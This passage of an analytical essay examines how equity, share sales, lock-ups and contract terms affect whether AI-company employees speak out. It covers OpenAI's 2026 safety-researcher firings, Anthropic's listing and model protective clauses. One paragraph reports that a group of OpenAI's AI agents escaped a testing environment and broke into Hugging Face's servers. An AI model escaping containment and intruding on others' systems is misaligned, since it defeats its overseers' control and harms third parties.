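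Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. This may have made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic equity, but he needed OpenAI's permission to sell his OpenAI equity. He published his warning about the whole industry even though it could have lowered the value of that equity or annoyed OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if he were trying, as an OpenAI shareholder, to hurt a competitor.

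Mills contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably after their stock vested". That is a guess, and even if it is right, it doesn't show that they waited for their money, because almost anyone who has spent several years at a technology company has some vested stock. Showing that a critic waited would require evidence that she had decided before the vesting date to speak and then put it off. None of these cases includes that evidence.

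### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI dismissed all three around October 1.

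OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). People use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks.

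The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports what each said about why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an October 8 joint letter, the researchers wrote that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that colleagues were afraid to speak.

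Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. OpenAI gave Korbak and Wang different reasons, which could mean that it found separate violations or that it went looking for them. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal.

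No one has reported how much equity the researchers held, how much of it had vested, or what happened to it. Under ordinary terms, they would have lost any unvested equity, and OpenAI's 2024 promise would protect the rest. Nothing in either side's published statements suggests that OpenAI threatened their equity or used it to bargain for silence. If they still hold vested equity, they criticised OpenAI publicly about a week after losing their salaries, while the company controlled their ability to turn that equity into cash.

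The dismissals bear more directly on employees who stayed. Suppose a researcher with $6 million of unvested equity thought that working closely with an outside safety group carried a 5% risk of dismissal. If she now puts the risk at 15%, her expected loss rises from $300,000 to $900,000. Her estimate could rise even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because she doesn't know what the three did wrong and so can't be sure how to avoid it. A clear public explanation would reassure her if the violations were serious. However, the evidence that colleagues have gone quiet comes from the dismissed researchers themselves, and many people with no equity would also worry about losing their jobs.

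### The staff letter of November 2023

Equity can also give employees a reason to speak. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive. Within days, about 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned the same week.

At the time, employees were waiting for a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. An employee who expected to sell $10 million of units might have received about $3 million at the previous sale's valuation, or nothing if the investors withdrew. Almost everyone with units therefore had a financial reason to want the crisis to end quickly, and Altman's return was the most likely way to save the sale. The sale went ahead in the following months.

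That makes equity a plausible part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that people signed for the money. Many admired Altman, distrusted a board that had barely explained itself, or feared for the company they had built. Nearly all their colleagues were signing too, which puts pressure on anyone who hesitates. Microsoft had also offered jobs to the whole staff, so threatening to leave was less risky than it sounds. Employees who left would have lost their unvested units, and their vested ones might have collapsed in value, but they could sign without giving up anything.

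One small comparison suggests that opinions mattered as well as money. When about 90% of the staff had signed, only five of the nine people who had written an OpenAI paper on automated interpretability (using AI to explain the inner workings of AI models) and still worked there had done so. Those researchers presumably had equity too, so if money alone had decided who signed, safety researchers should have signed at about the same rate as everyone else. But nine people are too few to prove much, and some may have been slow to sign.

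The letter also differed from criticism of a company's safety record. It challenged the directors, who had the formal power, but it supported the executive who was likely to run the company afterwards and protected the share price. An employee who supported the board had more to fear from speaking, because she would have opposed almost all her colleagues and, as it turned out, her future boss. The episode shows how a shareholder's interest might encourage only one side of a dispute to speak, without any threat from the employer.

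### Staff pressure on Greg Brockman

In 2026, OpenAI employees opposed the company's president, Greg Brockman, when doing so probably didn't serve their financial interest. Brockman and his wife Anna had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

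At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the group, one of them told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, OpenAI said in a published statement that it had not donated to any super PAC and that employees were free to take part in politics in a personal capacity. In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000, an average of about $31,000 each, to a rival super PAC created partly to counter the network Brockman backed.

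Stan (2026) reported on October 1, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman had eventually told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which was based on internal messages, credited employees with the reversal. Brockman had also faced intense criticism from outside the company, so staff pressure may have been only one of his reasons.

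Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political giving was closer to their main competitor's position than to their own leaders'. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they acted simply as shareholders, since looser regulation would probably let OpenAI release products faster and more cheaply, which should help its share price. Some employees may have thought that the damage to OpenAI's reputation would outweigh this gain, but it is at least as likely that they cared about the politics.

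Fear of losing equity did not stop them either, although they depended on OpenAI to sell their shares and probably had unvested grants to lose. The seven donors had even given publicly, since super PACs must disclose their donors.

But the risk was fairly low. OpenAI had stated in writing that employees could make such donations, and the complaint concerned an executive's personal spending. An engineer who revealed that the company had skipped a safety test would have no such assurance. Employees who objected together were also safer than one acting alone, because a company competing for researchers can't easily dismiss a large group of them.

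Earlier share sales may have helped. Someone who had sold millions of dollars of stock in October 2025 could give away $31,000 with little effect on their finances. It has not been reported whether any of the seven had sold stock, and a well-paid researcher could afford that sum from salary alone.

### The employees nobody hears from

These people are known because they acted. An employee who kept quiet to protect her shares leaves no letter or resignation post, so a list of outspoken employees will always make equity look less powerful than it may be.

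Suppose 200 employees at a company have a serious concern about safety, and ten of them publish it. Equity silenced nobody if only those ten would have spoken without it, but it silenced 50 people if 60 would have. An outsider sees ten critics in both cases, and all ten may have large holdings, so finding an eleventh shareholder who spoke out would barely help tell the cases apart. Measuring the effect of equity requires knowing how many employees would have spoken without it, and that number is unknown at every AI company.

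The people who speak are also unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger convictions than their colleagues, more savings outside the company or better job offers. Kokotajlo's refusal is impressive partly because few people would have done the same, so it is weak evidence about other employees.

Some shareholders stay silent because they have nothing to criticise, and others because they prefer to argue internally or dislike publicity, so silence alone does not show that someone's equity is keeping them quiet.

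A group's silence is more informative than one person's. When several prominent employees left OpenAI in May 2024, Piper observed that "no one who had once worked at OpenAI was talking", in a passage that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. It would be surprising if every former employee had been content, and the exit terms were an obvious explanation for the silence. But people who had signed those terms may have kept quiet because they feared a lawsuit or felt bound by their word, not because of the equity.

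Saunders is a rare example of someone whose silence was visible. When he resigned in February 2024, he announced his departure on an online forum without giving a reason, and answered "no comment" when asked why. By August, after OpenAI had lifted most of the old promises, he and Kokotajlo were publicly questioning the company's good faith. Gizmodo reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on May 22, 2024 that she had left and had safety concerns of her own. Her announcement came four days after Altman's first public promise about vested equity.

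Both cases fit the idea that people speak when a threat goes away, but other things had also changed. By August there was a bill to argue about, and Krueger had just resigned, so she may have spoken at the first natural opportunity.

### Does wealth silence staff or free them?

People who think equity silences staff point to how much employees can lose by criticising their company. Others argue that rich employees are freer than most workers because they can live without their next pay cheque. The first view can be true of an employee until she sells her shares, and the second once she has sold them.

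If cash makes people bolder, open dissent should rise after large share sales. Dissent at OpenAI did seem to rise in 2026, after the large sale in October 2025. But employees also had more to object to in 2026 because of the break-in at Hugging Face and a political fight over AI regulation. The effect of the sale can't be separated from the effect of these events without knowing which employees sold shares and which spoke out.

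It would be better to compare the cash each critic had already received with the equity the company could still affect, but no one in these cases has both figures on the public record. Kokotajlo's record comes closest to including both. He should have been among the easiest to silence, because most of his family's wealth was in units that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel. Coxon had wealth in one company's equity while he gave up another's, so either side could cite him as an example.

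The prospect of a huge loss doesn't always keep employees silent, since Kokotajlo accepted one. Most of OpenAI's departing staff signed the exit terms even though many had valuable holdings, so wealth doesn't guarantee that people will speak freely. The potential loss seems to matter less when employees act together. The 700 who signed in 2023 and the staff who challenged Brockman got much of what they wanted without any known loss, while Kokotajlo and Coxon decided alone and had to be ready to lose everything the company had promised them.

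## What a stock market listing changes

Kokotajlo and Coxon both spoke out while OpenAI controlled whether they could sell their equity in the company. A company loses most of that control when it lists on a stock exchange, but it can still dismiss people before their equity vests. For the first year or so after listing, other restrictions also limit when staff can sell.

### Selling without the company's permission

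Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed its offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. A holder whose shares are free of restrictions can now sell them through a broker without the board's approval or an invitation to a tender offer, and the buyer never learns who she is. If the company makes a tender offer for its listed shares, the all-holders rule now requires it to include her.

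After a listing, some shares still need paperwork before staff can sell them. Shares issued before the listing are still "restricted", as are those that staff later receive from existing options and RSUs, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, a model prospectus text from the law firm Cooley. Newly listed companies usually register their staff share plans soon afterwards, on a short document called Form S-8. A company could still be slow to clear a critic's older shares for sale, but she could easily use the market price to show a court what the delay had cost her.

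Ordinary employees could not sell in the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced that "selling stockholders" would supply 23,648,646 of the shares. According to Novaknown, each of the seven co-founders sold 3,378,378 shares, for about $280 million, and those sales make up the whole total. Employees had to wait for trading to open, but those who sold that day probably got a better price than the founders. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

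### Dismissal still costs unvested equity

A listed company can dismiss a critic as easily as a private one can, and the critic would lose any unvested equity, but it is unclear how much of the equity held by Anthropic's staff is unvested. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) traces the widely reported $232 billion figure to the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and 1.03 billion under RSUs. The figure values all those shares at the IPO price of $83, without subtracting what option holders must pay to exercise or separating vested equity from unvested. If a third of it were unvested, about $78 billion would depend on people keeping their jobs.

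A listing can make the threat of dismissal stronger. While a company is private, an employee may doubt that her unvested units will ever become cash. Once it lists, she can look up their price and expect to sell them soon after they vest. But she can also sell her vested shares as restrictions end, and the savings make dismissal easier to bear. A listing may therefore make an employee who joined a year earlier feel more tied to the company, and one who joined five years earlier feel much freer.

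Anthropic's new public shareholders have little power to change how it treats critics. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is owned by a company the co-founders control. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board.

### Anthropic's lock-up

A lock-up temporarily keeps existing holders from selling after a listing, usually so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Many lock-ups last about 180 days and then end all at once. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up. The company later chose to release shares in stages over about a year.

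The table uses figures that MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) took from the prospectus.

| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Shortly after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| In stages after later results | The rest |

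The first release covered directors and officers other than the founders, as well as current and former employees and consultants. The later ones also include Class N stock, which belongs mainly to Anthropic's business partners, so the table doesn't show how quickly staff in particular can sell. Lock-ups and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including those that holders may receive from options, RSUs and convertible notes. About a tenth of that total will be released by February 2.

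The first release included former employees, which matters a great deal to critics who have left. Anthropic could have limited it to current staff, much as OpenAI once set a lower cap for former employees. It is less clear how the cap on sales worked. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) described a cap of 10% of the whole group's locked-up holdings, subject to "other conditions" that it did not list. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their own shares. The two accounts agree if Anthropic applied the cap to each person equally. If it divided a group allowance differently, whoever divided it had some discretion.

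Suppose a former employee owned 40,000 vested shares and could sell 10% of them on the first day. She would have received about $389,000 before tax at that day's closing price. By November 24, when the shares closed at $81.91, her other 36,000 would have lost about $549,000 in value. Employees who wait longer can lose more. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs.

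A lock-up can also make it harder to keep options after leaving. An employee with the common 90-day exercise deadline who resigned on December 1, 2026, would have to exercise her options by March 1, 2027, when most of the company's locked-up shares still could not be sold. She might have to pay the exercise price and any tax from her savings.

These losses affect critics and loyal employees alike, and the dated releases don't depend on the company's goodwill. A lock-up gives someone leverage over a particular person only if they can release some holders early and not others. Holders usually promise the underwriters, the banks that run the offering, that they won't sell during the lock-up, and the lead banks can waive that promise. Many staff also make a similar promise to the company, called a "market standoff", in their grant agreements. Anthropic's shares are subject to both kinds of agreement,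 but it is unclear who can waive them.

A company that could influence who receives a lock-up waiver might help people it favours sell first, much as it could when it controlled tender offers. Under FINRA's rules, the lead bank must announce a waiver for an officer or director at least two business days in advance. The rule does not cover ordinary employees, so favouritism among them would be harder to see. There is no known case of Anthropic or its banks refusing a critic a waiver they gave to others.

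### Trading windows and preset selling plans

Even after a lock-up ends, an employee can't always sell. US law forbids insiders to trade on material non-public information, meaning facts that the public doesn't know and a reasonable investor would consider important. Listed companies therefore usually let most staff trade only in a window of a few weeks after each set of results. Even during that window, they may bar trading by people who know a secret, such as a pending acquisition or a serious security breach.

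Insider-trading law gives a listed company a new, smaller kind of discretion over employees' share sales. A safety researcher investigating an undisclosed incident could be barred from selling for months, and the company would usually be right to stop her, because selling might be a crime. But a manager who wanted to retaliate against a critic could also claim that the critic knew too much to trade, and the critic would have trouble disproving this without revealing what she knew. The restriction is still much milder than exclusion from a private company's sales, because it ends once the information becomes public or out of date. A company's trading policy also usually stops applying to an employee soon after she leaves, although the law continues to apply.

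In July 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic might go further and require all employees to sell through preset plans, according to 茄子 (2026), in *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票*, a Chinese account of the report. Such plans are called 10b5-1 plans, after the SEC rule that governs them. The employee sets the amounts, dates or prices of her sales in advance, while she has no material inside information. Her broker then carries out the sales even if she has since learned some. For an ordinary employee, the first sale must come at least 30 days after she adopts the plan.

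The law firm Gibson Dunn found that only 13% of companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, required or encouraged even their directors and top executives to trade solely through such plans. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said more companies were considering plans for all staff, especially startups with a lot of confidential technology. She said the main drawback was that employees lose flexibility. Anthropic had not decided whether to adopt the idea when The Information reported on it, and it is unclear whether the company ever did.

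A preset plan could protect a critic as well as restrict her. Suppose an employee's plan sells 1,000 shares a month. If she has a dispute with her manager in March, the April sale can still go ahead without anyone's approval. But if she needs $300,000 for a lawyer that month and the plan raises only $80,000, a mandatory plan could stop her from selling more. She also can't properly adopt a plan after discovering a material safety problem that the company hasn't disclosed.

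Anthropic considered preset plans partly to keep information flowing freely among its staff. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave employees two long talks a month on a range of topics and sometimes spoke bluntly on the company's internal messaging system. Sharing more information could leave more employees unable to trade, so a listed company has a reason to tell them less. That could weaken staff criticism without any financial threat, because engineers can't object to a failed safety test they never hear about.

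### What insiders may say

Securities law restricts trading on secrets more than it restricts criticism. An employee may break insider trading law if she sells her shares and then publishes damaging confidential information, or if she gives that information to a friend so that the friend can sell. But if she publishes an opinion publicly and hasn't traded on it beforehand, she has not given any investor an unfair advantage. The company may still accuse her of breaking a confidentiality agreement.

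The US Supreme Court considered a whistleblower's position in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance company Equity Funding, told an analyst, Raymond Dirks, that the company had fraudulently and vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and discussed his findings with clients, who sold their shares before the scandal broke. The SEC censured him, but the court overturned the censure. The court held that Secrist and the other insiders had not committed the breach of duty that would make such a tip illegal, because they wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing personally, and that Dirks therefore had not committed one either.

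That ruling protects a critic with good motives from one kind of accusation. But an engineer may still not know whether a safety result is "material", and a warning about insider trading from the company's lawyers could persuade her to say nothing. Such a warning can discourage lawful criticism even when the company issues it in good faith.

### A share price that colleagues watch

A private company's share price changes mainly when investors agree a new one, perhaps twice a year. After a listing, it changes every few seconds while the market is open, and employees can watch it while a colleague is in the news. A 1% fall from $81.91 would take about $2.3 billion off the value of the shares covered by Anthropic's staff options and RSUs. That averages more than $430,000 for each of its 5,300 employees, though some of those awards may belong to people who have left.

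An employee who might ignore a threat from management could find it harder to ignore a friend who was planning to buy a house with money from their shares. This pressure can arise without a contract term or a decision by the company. It is probably strongest during the lock-up, when colleagues can see the price fall but can't sell most of their shares.

However, the share price is a poor measure of the damage a critic has done, because other factors affect it far more. Anthropic's shares fell 9% on their second day of trading, to $88.30, and MarketWatch attributed the stock's weakness to the billions of locked-up shares that holders could eventually sell. A listing also gives critics a new audience in investors, who want to know about risks that could make the shares fall. No study has measured whether staff at AI companies speak more or less after a listing.

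### SpaceX, OpenAI and companies still private

When SpaceX listed in June 2026, it also used a lock-up that ends in stages. Its power to ban people from tender offers now gives it almost no leverage, because a banned person can sell her unlocked shares on the exchange. It is less clear whether SpaceX can still buy back vested shares soon after an employee leaves, as some older awards allowed. Contracts often end such rights at a listing, but a dismissed employee with one of those awards would need to check hers.

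OpenAI's staff still depend on the company for chances to sell their shares. It plans to list in the first half of 2027 but has not set a date. OpenAI filed its draft listing papers confidentially, so the SEC can review them before the public sees them. It must publish them at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it presents its shares to investors. Until the papers are public, employees may not learn how long the lock-up will last or whether former staff will get the same terms as current staff.

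Preparing for a listing can also give a company a reason to ask staff to keep quiet. US law limits how a company may promote its shares before and during an offering, to prevent it from hyping its stock, and lawyers often advise employees not to discuss the business in public. The law does not forbid employees from criticising their employer's safety testing, but a broadly worded memo might make them think it does.

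Other AI developers that were private at the start of 2026 include France's Mistral and two US companies founded by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. If its contracts allow, such a company can refuse share transfers and choose who joins a share sale while it stays private. Much less is known about these companies' equity terms than about OpenAI's.

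## Contracts that keep equity separate from speech

A private company can give up most of its leverage over vested equity long before it goes public by changing its equity agreements. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 13 current and former AI company staff asked developers not to retaliate for risk-related criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". This phrase is broad enough to cover excluding someone from a share sale as well as cancelling their equity.

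A company could copy that promise into its grant agreements, but an employee who relied on it would have to prove that the company acted because of her criticism. Terms that don't mention speech would be easier to enforce. If the company must invite every holder to a share sale, a critic who gets no invitation only has to show that she owned vested shares.

### Vested equity that no release can affect

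Under the simplest protective term, equity belongs to the employee once it vests, and nothing she signs or refuses to sign afterwards can reduce it. The company can still ask her for a general release when she leaves, but it must offer something new in return, such as severance pay. Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples has $600,000 of vested units, and the company offers her $50,000 of severance for a release that includes a promise not to criticise it. If she refuses, she gives up the severance but keeps her units, whereas under OpenAI's old terms she would have risked the whole $600,000.

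A company that keeps equity separate from speech can still offer severance in exchange for silence. Anthropic used to include non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements, and at least one employee who left in 2022 also had to keep the agreement itself secret. An Anthropic co-founder wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied such clauses to vested equity and was removing them from its standard agreements. A company can go further by promising never to pay for silence about safety.

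The grant agreement, including its protective term, should also prevail over exit papers and policies that the company writes later, and the company should need the holder's written consent to change the agreement. In one exit letter, OpenAI declared that a departing employee had withdrawn as a member "notwithstanding anything" to the contrary in the unit grant agreements or the agreements governing the entities that held staff equity. A letter probably can't override a contract that gives the employee better rights, but someone without a lawyer might assume that it can. Delaware's courts tend to enforce contracts as written, so these terms would favor the employee.

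### Repurchase only after a finding of misconduct

A ban on all repurchases would protect equity holders who criticize the company, but also those who steal from it. A narrower term would let the company buy back vested equity only after a court or neutral arbitrator found that the holder had committed one of a few listed acts, such as theft, fraud or the deliberate disclosure of trade secrets. The company would have to bring and prove the case, and the holder would keep her shares in the meantime. If the company could take the shares first, she might not be able to afford a lawyer to get them back.

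The list has to be short and exact, because many critics reveal something that isn't public. Saunders draws a usable distinction in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety systems that give the company no such advantage. If the engineer revealed that managers had ignored a failed safety test, she might have broken a confidentiality agreement. The company could then sue her for any loss it could prove, but it couldn't take her shares under this term.

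The contract should also fix the repurchase price, for example at the price in the latest share sale. The company would then have to claim compensation for any harm separately and show how large it was. Arbitration is usually private, so the holder also needs the right to publish the decision. Otherwise the company could keep her from discussing the dispute by starting arbitration.

### More time to exercise options

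Most startups apply the usual 90-day exercise deadline even to options without special tax treatment, for which tax law sets no such deadline, according to *Post-termination exercise period*, a newsletter from the equity-software company EquityList. Lapsed options return to the company's pool for staff grants, so the company benefits when a departing employee can't afford to exercise.

EquityList reports that more companies now give departing employees one, five or even ten years to exercise their options. With five years, the engineer wouldn't have to find $60,000 within three months of leaving, and she could wait until a listing or share sale established what her options were worth. She might lose some tax benefits by waiting, but she could decide whether that was worth it.

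Everyone should get the longer period in the original grant, so that the company can't trade extra time for a promise of silence.

### Gifts to a charity or trust

A holder who wants to give shares away needs a contractual right to do so, because the company's support for giving may not last. The contract could let her transfer vested equity to a registered charity or a family trust after giving notice. The company could refuse only for a reason listed in the contract, such as a breach of securities law, and would have to answer within ten business days. The charity or trust would also need the holder's right to join share sales, or it might own stock it could never sell.

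OpenAI's November 2025 donation round shows what can go wrong without such a right. A source told Field that the company delivered on its promise about 18 months late and had used the prospect of donations to attract recruits. It then gave holders much less time to decide than the 20 business days a tender offer required. Some had fewer units left to give because they hadn't known a round was coming.

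Anthropic matches employees' donations, and the match needs protection too. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part, and that the company gives three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimates the pledges at about $23 billion, enough to draw roughly $53 billion in matching stock at $95 a share. If a company withheld a three-for-one match from a critic who had pledged $5 million, her charity would lose $15 million. The contract should therefore fix the match when she makes the pledge.

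### A model clause on access to sales

Former staff also need an enforceable right to join every sale, and a way to challenge any exclusion. A short clause could read:

> Whenever the Company arranges a sale of equity for more than one holder, it shall invite every holder of vested equity, including former employees, at the same time and offer them the same price, limits and conditions. If holders offer more than buyers want, the Company shall reduce each holder's sale by the same percentage. It shall not require any seller to promise not to criticise it. The Company may exclude a holder only if a court or neutral arbitrator has found that the holder stole from the Company, defrauded it or deliberately disclosed its trade secrets. While such a case is pending, the court or arbitrator may order the holder's proceeds into escrow. The Company shall give an excluded holder written reasons before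 the sale closes, and the holder may appeal to a neutral arbitrator at the Company's expense. If the appeal succeeds, the Company shall buy what the holder could have sold, at the sale price. This clause continues after employment ends and prevails over any other document. The Company may change it only with the holder's written consent.

In escrow, a neutral party holds the money until the case ends. The court or arbitrator decides whether to require escrow, because a company that could freeze the money on its own could file a weak case against a critic just before each sale.

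The clause doesn't oblige the company to hold a sale, so the company could punish a critic by holding none, but that would hurt all its other shareholders too. It could also buy shares privately from favoured employees one at a time, although that would be slow at a company with thousands of staff.

### A critic, a leaker and a competitor's employee

Suppose three former engineers each own 3,000 vested shares, and the company arranges a sale at $200 a share, limited to 1,000 shares per person.

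The first employee has published an article about weak safety testing without revealing any secrets. The company must invite her to the share sale, where she can sell 1,000 shares for $200,000. If it excludes her because she "broke company policy", she can show the arbitrator that breaking a policy is not a ground for exclusion, and the company then has to buy the shares itself. She does not have to prove that anyone wanted to punish her for the article.

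The second has leaked the company's model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are clearly a trade secret under Saunders's definition, so the company can exclude her from the sale once it proves that she leaked them deliberately. If the sale takes place before the ruling, an arbitrator can put her $200,000 in escrow. She keeps her shares unless the company also uses its repurchase right, and it can sue her for the damage. Even if she wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model, she could have done that without releasing it. A safety report that also reveals how the model works would be a harder case. The arbitrator would have to decide whether the report would help a competitor copy the system and whether she meant to disclose that part.

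The third former employee has joined a competitor. The clause entitles him to sell on the same terms as the others, but the company may have to show sellers sensitive information about its business. It could require all sellers to promise to use the sale documents only to decide whether to sell, or it could delay the sale until its most sensitive negotiations are public. Some employers would still find that too risky. A weaker clause could let them hold a separate sale for competitors' staff on the same day, at the same price and with the same limit, though those sellers might have to decide with less information. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI had stopped separating competitors' staff from other former employees, so at least one leading developer thought the risk was manageable.

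### What AI companies have put in writing

No AI company is known to have given former staff a clause like this. Most of the companies' written commitments are policies or statements, which a company can usually change without asking the people who depend on them. Former staff could enforce a binding term in court, and the company couldn't withdraw it without their consent.

| Commitment | Where it appears | How firmly it binds |
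|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will not cancel vested units | Message to former staff, May 2024 | A direct promise, but weaker than a contract term |
| OpenAI gives current and former staff the same sales limit | Document in its equity software, June 2024 | A policy, unless OpenAI has added it to its contracts |
| Anthropic will not enforce old non-disparagement clauses against people raising safety concerns | Public statement by a co-founder, 2024 | A policy, though former staff could point to it in court |
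| Anthropic matches employees' donations | Plan documents filed with the SEC | Depends on the plan's terms for changing or ending the match |
| Anthropic's co-founders will give away 80% of their equity | Registration statement, 2026 | Not legally binding |

In a message quoted by Bloomberg, OpenAI said it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". This was firmer than an ordinary policy because the company sent it directly to the people it affected. US courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, so a former employee who criticised OpenAI because of the message could argue that the promise was binding, but she might have to go to court to find out whether it was. The pledges by Anthropic's co-founders would be hard to rely on in this way because the company's registration statement describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

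Anthropic offered its 2026 share sale to "certain current and former employees", according to Inshorts' *Anthropic allows employees to sell shares at $350 billion valuation*, which cites Bloomberg. Eligibility for one such sale did not give anyone a right to join the next.

A public listing makes a company's terms easier to check. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists equity plans, severance terms and donation-matching terms among the 33 exhibits Anthropic filed. Staff at private companies usually have to rely on their own copies or on leaks.

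### Employers' objections

Employers can reasonably object that they need to protect secrets, and that a leaker shouldn't collect millions in the next share sale. This objection rules out any contract that lets holders sell regardless of what they have done. The model clause satisfies it by letting the company exclude a proven leaker. The objection does little to justify SpaceX's old rule, under which the company itself could decide who had been "dishonest". Waiting for an arbitrator delays the penalty, but escrow keeps the money from the leaker in the meantime, and no financial penalty can recall leaked weights.

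Companies also want to control who owns their shares. After Anthropic declared sales through certain platforms void in May 2026, publicly traded funds that marketed exposure to its stock plunged, and investors who had used the platforms didn't know whether their shares had any legal standing, according to The Next Web. That is a strong argument against letting staff sell to anyone they like, but not against equal access to the company's own sales, where the company approves the buyer and usually ends up with fewer former employees as owners. It also supports limiting gifts to registered charities and family trusts, but not letting the company veto a charity because the charity campaigns against it.

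A company worried about competitors' influence can restrict employees' voting rights without restricting their financial stake. Anthropic does this with its Class E stock, which carries a vote but no claim to money. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose this stock.

A third objection is that cash for buybacks is limited. This rules out a right to make the company buy shares on demand, which could leave it short of money for salaries or computing. It doesn't rule out equal access, which only changes how sellers share a fixed sum. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's December 2024 sale, SoftBank would have spent the same $1.6 billion whether current staff sold first or all sellers were cut back equally.

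Outside investors can also provide the cash. Anthropic bought the shares itself in its 2025 sale, which was worth several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It brought in outside investors for the far larger sale in 2026.

The most serious objection to equal access is retention, because an employee who can sell just as easily after leaving has one less reason to stay. However, her unvested equity is still a reason to stay. If the engineer resigned with 1,200 unvested units, she would lose $240,000 whatever the rules on vested shares. Generous terms also help companies recruit, and Nusca attributed OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff to the competition for talent.

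The retention argument does rule out full vesting for people who resign early. It also gives employers a respectable reason to let current staff sell first when a sale is oversubscribed, as OpenAI does. A fixed priority rule can leave former employees unable to sell anything in that sale, but it doesn't let a manager single out a critic. An employer that rejects equal cutbacks could keep that priority, reserve perhaps 10% of each sale for former staff and accept the rest of the model clause. In a $100 million sale, former staff could then sell at least $10 million regardless of demand from current staff, and the company couldn't choose which former staff got to sell.

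## Laws that protect equity from retaliation

No AI company is known to have given former staff a contractual right to join every share sale, so a former employee who criticizes the company may have to rely on whistleblower statutes. These apply regardless of the terms of her contract, but legislators wrote most of them with dismissal in mind, which she no longer faces.

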